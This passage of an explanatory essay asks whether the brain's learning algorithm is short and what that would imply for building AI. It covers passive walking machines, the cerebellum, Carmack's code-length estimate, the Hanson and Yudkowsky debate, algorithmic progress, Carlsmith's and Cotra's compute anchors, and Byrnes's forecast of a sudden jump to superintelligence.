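Supporters of embodied cognition think that the body is part of how an animal thinks, rather than just equipment for its brain. Walking is one of their clearest examples. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a pair of mechanical legs that could walk with no motor, sensor or computer:

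1. Someone sets the legs moving down a gentle slope.
2. One leg swings forward like a pendulum while the body rolls over the other.
3. The swinging foot hits the ground, and the machine loses a little energy.
4. The machine regains this energy as it moves downhill, and the next step begins.

The shape and weight of the legs keep the steps regular, which in an ordinary walking robot is the job of a program. They also save energy. Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport,

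*c* = *E* / (*mgd*)

where *E* is the energy used, *m* the mass, *g* the strength of gravity and *d* the distance. A machine that walks down a slope at an angle γ gets all its energy from the drop, so *c* is sin γ, or about 0.05 for a slope of three degrees. In 2005 Steven Collins and colleagues reported that a similar machine with small motors could walk on level ground at a cost of about 0.2, the same as a person. They estimated the cost for ASIMO, Honda's famous humanoid, at 3.2.

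A well-designed leg can therefore make the controller's program shorter. Some of the information needed for walking is in the bones and tendons, so measuring the brain's design without the body's would leave it out. But this applies only to tasks in which the body's mechanics can replace some of the control. Deciding where to walk, for example, still requires a controller.

Others argue that even abstract thought depends on acting in the world. Fast Company Middle East's *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles* predicts that systems built on these principles will replace deep learning. Sutton told Patel that language models mimic what people say, whereas intelligence means understanding one's world. Levine argues more modestly that a robot with a job to do has a reason to notice some things and ignore others, which may help it learn from video. People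 also use physical experience to think about abstract subjects, as when they say that a company has momentum.

Language models are the main evidence against the strong version of this argument, since they can solve problems and write programs without having moved anything. They learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have picked up some of what those people learned by acting. If so, a machine can acquire that knowledge secondhand. According to Brooks, Turing wrote in 1948 that a sure way to make an intelligent machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery and let it "roam the countryside", but concluded that this was too difficult for the technology of the time.

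A simulated body in a simulated world would be another way around the problem. George Hotz, who founded a company that makes driving software, argues (writing as geohot, 2022) that the simulator would have to be extremely good, and that building real robots is easier. Levine adds that a simulation lets a machine practice but can't teach it anything about the world beyond what the simulation's makers or data supplied.

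### The cerebellum

The number of neurons in the cerebellum seems to support the idea that movement is the hard part. The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a study of four male brains, in which about 69 billion neurons, or 80%, were in the cerebellum. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found almost 98% of them in the cerebellum, perhaps because the elephant has to control its trunk.

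The number of neurons in the cerebellum is a poor guide to the length of its design, since nearly all of them are granule cells in much the same small circuit. The cerebellum also does more than control movement. It has connections to the prefrontal cortex, and adults with cerebellar damage can have trouble with planning, language and emotion as well as balance.

A few people are born without a cerebellum. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old Chinese woman who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed that she had no cerebellum. She hadn't walked by herself until she was seven, and she still had slurred speech and an unsteady walk, but she was married and had a daughter. Jonathan Keleher, an American who was also born without a cerebellum, has held an office job and lived on his own. Others have had much more serious disabilities, often because other parts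 of their brains were abnormal too. These cases show that people can think and live fairly independently without the part of the brain that normally holds most of its neurons, although their movement is impaired for life.

A lack of good hands seriously limits some physical work, and poor control limits much more of it. Neither has kept people with severe physical disabilities from becoming intelligent. Learning may still require some way to act and see the results, but a keyboard or a pair of eyes might be enough. The sensors-and-actuators view is most convincing as an explanation of why robots can't yet do a plumber's job. It isn't evidence that the program behind human reasoning is short, because a hand would be just as hard to build if that program were very long.

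## What a small brain algorithm would imply for building AI

Building a mind mainly requires writing the code, finding the ideas behind it, collecting training data and paying for computing power. A short program puts a useful limit only on the amount of code, although people who think the brain's algorithm is small sometimes conclude that AI will be easy in all four respects.

### Lines of code

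If the brain's learning algorithm fits in a certain number of lines, an AI's learning algorithm doesn't need to be longer than that. The first one that works may still be longer, since the first working version of most software is longer and clumsier than it needs to be. The limit applies to a whole AI only if the brain's starting wiring and teaching signals can also be specified in a few lines.

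John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, made the best-known estimate of the length. In 2022 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the code for general AI would probably be tens of thousands of lines, not millions, and that one person could conceivably write it. At forty characters a line, 50,000 lines would be two megabytes, which is six times the size of nanochat and about a thirtieth of the functional DNA in Rands's estimate. Carmack based the number on his judgement as a programmer and didn't calculate it from anything measurable.

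In the podcast's *John Carmack* episode, he also said that a thief could carry the whole program away on a thumb drive but would still have to build the right data centre and provide a "life experience curriculum" to train it. He guessed that it would need thousands of graphics processors just to run, perhaps at $1,000 an hour, though the same machines might run 128 copies at once. He expected the price to fall a thousandfold over a couple of decades.

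### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the number of insights

Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail* reports that Carmack thinks general AI is half a dozen insights away and puts the chance of initial success by 2030 at 60%. In 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were needed. We can't tell from the program's length whether either of them is right, just as we couldn't from the genome's, since two megabytes would have room for 16,000 insights of 1,000 bits each.

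Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research before he became an economist, doubts that insights matter most. When he and Yudkowsky first debated this in 2008, he defended Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat had started in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat believed that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and that one with enough knowledge could read and learn the rest on its own. Hanson agreed that a mind's ability comes mostly from the large amount of content it has accumulated. He also argued that most technological progress comes from many small improvements. If AI is similar, no team could get far ahead of the others by finding a few ideas.

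Yudkowsky thought that a machine with the right architecture would acquire its own content, and that typing facts into a machine with the wrong architecture achieves little. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for this. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had learned partly from human games. Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task, and that computers have long used simple, general tools to beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. He wanted to see one system do well across a wide range of jobs.

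Language models now do that, and they learn from text rather than from facts entered by hand, so Yudkowsky was right that a general learner can pick up its own content. But that content comes from trillions of words in which people recorded what they knew, and an untrained network can do almost nothing. Developers also keep adding more. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. This is close to what Hanson expected, though Patel sees it as another sign that the models learn inefficiently.

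### Copying the learning rules instead of the knowledge

Even if most of a mind is content, an engineer who had the brain's learning rules could let a machine learn the content. Byrnes thinks these rules are much easier to work out than what a brain learns with them. Artificial networks are a good precedent. A programmer can read nanoGPT's training code in an afternoon, but nobody can explain what each of the 124 million trained parameters does.

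Evolved designs are hard to understand, though. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in 1996 through simulated evolution on a real, reprogrammable chip. It worked with 37 logic gates, which seemed too few. It used the parts in strange ways, and ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Byrnes expects neurons to be full of similar surprises, but he thinks an engineer can ignore most of them, as with the neurons that drive a crab's stomach. The cortex predicts what will happen and chooses actions that bring rewards, so he reasons that any odd mechanism in it must help with that in a way people can understand.

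He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus. An inborn response might have helped human ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others, and nobody could reconstruct a simple reason for it. He therefore predicts that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the complete design of a worm with 100 neurons. He admits that few people share his view and that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries.

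The record so far gives some support to those neuroscientists. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes says there are dozens of theories about what the six layers of the cortex do, and that they all conflict with one another. None has led to a program with anything like the cortex's abilities.

### Why a short program can be hard to find

A program of *n* bits is one of 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible strings, far too many to try one by one even for a short program, so the search needs something to guide it. Suppose a machine starts only when all 1,000 of its switches are in the right position. If a light comes on beside each switch that is set correctly, anyone can start the machine in at most 1,000 flips. Without the lights, nobody will start it except by extraordinary luck. The difficulty of finding the brain's algorithm therefore depends less on its length than on how well an incomplete version works.

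Byrnes expects language models to already be better than incomplete versions of the algorithm at nearly everything those versions can do, which would help explain why nobody has found the algorithm. He points out that people took decades to clear up the confusion about cause and effect in statistics, although Judea Pearl's solution looks simple in hindsight. But if partial versions give researchers so little guidance, the algorithm could stay hidden for a very long time.

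Evolution found an algorithm for intelligence without understanding anything, but this is only weak evidence that the search can't be too hard, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in 2012. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how hard that was would live on one of those planets. People would therefore see the same success in their own past whether it was likely or almost impossible.

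Some evidence avoids this problem. Octopuses and crows can solve puzzles, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Human observers would exist even if octopuses were stupid, so octopus intelligence suggests that evolution can produce a fair amount of intelligence without great luck. It is weaker evidence about how easily human-level intelligence evolves, because neither octopuses nor crows do science. Shulman and Bostrom also found that the conclusion depends on how people should reason from their own existence. One rule, the self-indication assumption, favours theories in which more observers exist, and therefore the view that intelligence evolves easily. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept this rule.

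Engineers have a large advantage over evolution because they can study working brains. They can also keep an idea that doesn't work yet, whereas every one of a person's ancestors had to survive and reproduce.

### Whether a few innovations produced most of the progress

The history of language models can help test whether progress comes from a few insights or many small ones. Researchers compare two training methods by how much computing each needs to reach the same performance. If the old method needs *C* operations and the new one needs *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

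Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer and changed one part at a time, such as the function each artificial neuron applies to its input, back to an older version. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over an older kind of network, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

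The older network was an LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time while updating a running memory. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, they found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. At an easy level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations. At a harder level, it needed 29 times as many. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gave these gains:

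| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for gains that multiply. Hoffmann's work on Chinchilla produced the better balance by correcting an earlier formula that recommended too little text.

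If this is right, two changes produced most of the measured progress. But the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 assumes that the trend continues as computing grows by about another factor of 100,000. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "heroically extrapolating". The total is also lower than Ho's by a factor of 6.5. Counting the transformer as "one innovation" is questionable too, because it combined several ideas from the previous few years, including attention (the method that lets each token draw on information from others).

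Data may have mattered more than any of these changes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from different years, and trained small networks on the combinations. Newer text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. They warn that larger models may be less sensitive to the quality of their training text. They also think newer designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a comparison of small networks can't measure.

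Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), though he says he is no expert on the subject. He guesses that changes to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, which can now match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, about 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better text for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and didn't measure them.

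The evidence on learning algorithms fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a few ideas account for most of the progress, while the evidence on text fits Hanson's view of content. Neither is evidence about how many ideas are still missing. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, which also shows how researchers could overlook an important idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might even do worse than others in small tests and better in large ones, so a researcher without much computing power would have no reason to keep it.

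### Training data

A short learning algorithm could need any amount of data, since whatever isn't built in has to come from training. A childhood's experience is enough for a person, and it should also be enough for a machine that copied everything relevant about a child, including the starting wiring and the drives that direct attention. But this limit on data comes from how well children learn, and another program of the same length could need a million times as much.

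Byrnes thinks a machine with the brain's algorithm would be easy to supply with training data. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he expects it to get nearly all its experience from videos, books and virtual worlds, with a little practice in the real world at the end. Getting enough data for current systems is harder. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow progress but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

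### The computing in a human lifetime

The length of a program also says nothing about how long it runs, so estimates of the computing power that human-level AI needs have to start somewhere else. One approach is to estimate how much computing a brain does while growing up. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the most careful estimate of the brain's speed in 2020. One of his methods works like this:

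1. The brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
2. Each one receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, on average.
3. A computer might need between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal.
4. Multiplying the low numbers gives 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10<sup>17</sup>.

The middle of that range is 10<sup>15</sup>. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the total for a person growing up is

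10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> operations

Developers have already gone far beyond this. The largest published estimates for training a single AI model are about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 500 lifetimes. (Companies rarely reveal these numbers, so outsiders have to work them out from the hardware and the training time.)

The brain estimate may be too low. At 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, a lifetime comes to 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the excess shrinks to a factor of five. It would disappear if the chemistry inside each synapse did a lot of computing that engineers would need to reproduce. Current algorithms may also get less out of each operation than the brain does. The lifetime figure also leaves out the head start that evolution gives a child.

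The two totals also produce different abilities. A large language model learns dozens of languages and the contents of medical and legal textbooks, which no person does in thirty years, yet it still lacks some human abilities. Nobody knows how much each of these explanations contributes. But if Carlsmith's middle estimate is about right, developers already have enough computing power to match a human childhood, and anything AI still lacks must be due to the algorithm, the data or the starting state.

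### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons of this kind to forecast when somebody would train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She called the comparisons anchors. Three of them came from biology:

- The lifetime anchor started from the 10<sup>24</sup> operations of a human childhood. She multiplied this by about 1,000, on the assumption that engineers would be less efficient than nature, and got 10<sup>27</sup>.
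- The evolution anchor covered all the computing in the nervous systems of human ancestors and their contemporaries, over about a billion years. It came to roughly 10<sup>41</sup>.
- The genome anchor imagined a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, which would get feedback only after long stretches of experience, as evolution does. It came to roughly 10<sup>33</sup>.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast and most of the rest to estimates that scaled up the neural networks of the time. Her median date was 2050. In 2022 she revised it to about 2040.

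Byrnes objected to the genome anchor because he thinks a genome is like the code a programmer writes, not like the parameters training adjusts. In his view, engineers would write the learning algorithm themselves, so they wouldn't need to repeat evolution's search on a computer.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes argued that the lifetime anchor deserved much more weight. Cotra had doubted it for two main reasons. Neural networks seemed to need far more data than a person gets, and nobody had produced anything transformative even though several companies could already have paid for 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which cost about $10 million in 2019. Byrnes replied that if the brain uses a very different algorithm that nobody has discovered, the data needs of current networks are irrelevant, and no company could have produced transformative AI just by paying for more computation.

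Byrnes also thought Cotra's factor of 1,000 counted the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> was already the number of operations a computer would need, not the number of events in the brain. Byrnes expected the right factor to be well below 1, because an engineer who understood the algorithm wouldn't have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them.

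He is right about the double counting if 10<sup>15</sup> is enough to reproduce what matters in a brain. He has weaker grounds for expecting a factor below 1, because that assumes the brain's algorithm has a shorter equivalent on a computer. Circuits that produce a simple rhythm may have one, but nobody knows whether learning in the cortex does.

Since 2020, training runs have passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations and reached about half of Cotra's adjusted figure of 10<sup>27</sup>. Her figure was for the algorithms of 2020, so even a modest improvement since then means the largest runs have effectively passed it. These runs have produced very capable systems, but not yet a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is some evidence against the idea that a lifetime's computing would be enough with any reasonable algorithm. It isn't evidence against Byrnes's version, since nobody has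 run the algorithm he has in mind. The evolution anchor is still 200 trillion times larger than the largest run.

### Two forecasts

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes makes an even more extreme prediction than he did in 2021. He expects someone to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, probably in 5 to 25 years. He thinks it will be possible to train a system with this core to human level on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022.

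These claims imply far less computing than Carlsmith's estimate. A gaming card performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second at best and would take more than 300 years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. A thousandth of PaLM's total would take one card about nine months, or 20 cards two weeks, which is about how long Byrnes expects training to take. He bases the numbers on his own opinions about what the brain computes, and the essay doesn't argue for them in detail.

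He also expects the change to be sudden. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in almost every field. This would take two years at most. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on current methods.

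His reasons go roughly like this:

1. All human abilities come from one brain design. Nobody has to redesign the brain before a person can learn to run a company or operate a new kind of robot.
2. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they become useful early but have trouble going beyond what people know.
3. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. Most of the difficulty would lie in reaching human level at all.
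4. A system that could reach that level could then go past it with more neurons, more speed and many copies that share what they learn.
5. Something would have to hold the system back for a long time near human level to make the change gradual, and he can't think of anything that would.

Several readers disputed that a simple core would make development quick. One replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that modern language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years of research to reach their current state. Byrnes later answered that much of the work on language models went into data and into running on huge numbers of processors, neither of which a brain-like system would need. His answer depends on his low estimates of data and computing being correct. Another reader in the same discussion saw no reason to expect a discovery soon, since neuroscientists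 have been looking for the brain's algorithm for so long. Somebody replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford training runs on the scale of a brain.

Other people expect hardware to slow any sudden change. Carmack doubts a fast change because data centres take years to build. A participant in the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* guessed that better software alone could improve AI by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before further progress required slow, expensive changes to hardware. Another replied that such arguments seem to rule out too much, since they would also have made the leap from other animals to people look impossible.

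The alternative forecast is that developers will reach human-level AI by continuing to improve current systems, with more computing, better data and more practice on tasks that a program can mark. On this view, there is no missing core that has to arrive all at once. Epoch AI guesses that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, counting the training that follows the main run, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. It also notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. AI systems may speed this up by doing some of the research themselves. Patel and Han report a suggestion that these systems could do well at improving training text, since they can test which text helps.

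How fast that could go depends on whether better algorithms need more computing to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two formulas for an AI's capability *C*, where *A* is the quality of its algorithm and *T* is its training compute:

*C* = *A* × *T*

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *A* and *T* are both 10, so that *C* is 100 under either formula. If researchers then raise *A* to 1,000, the first formula gives 10,000, but the second still gives 100 until they also get more computing power. The second formula is deliberately extreme, but the transformer's growing advantage suggests that it is partly right. The same work suggests another explanation, which is that researchers developed algorithms suited to large amounts of computing because they had large amounts to use. If so, they might find different improvements when computing is scarce.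 Either way, a lack of computing power wouldn't limit Byrnes's new algorithm, because it would need so little.

Some prominent researchers hold views in between. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a new age of research to follow. New ideas may well be necessary, but they could differ from the ones the brain uses and arrive gradually.

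Language models already write programs and solve hard mathematical problems using an algorithm that looks very little like the cortex. The more they can do, the weaker the case that engineers must find the brain's algorithm first. If they come to do everything a person can, engineers won't have needed the brain's algorithm, but we still won't know whether it is short, just as building a successful aeroplane doesn't show how complicated a bird's wing is. If language models stop improving before then, the missing part could turn out to be long.

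Byrnes wrote in 2025 that we would probably find out quite soon whether language models can reach superintelligence. He doesn't think they can, and his test is whether an AI can found a company and build it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. A system could take over a great deal of human work and still fail this test. His prediction about the new algorithm will be harder to check in advance. He expects it to look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence, so the lack of a promising candidate today fits his prediction, but it would also be what we'd see if no such algorithm existed.
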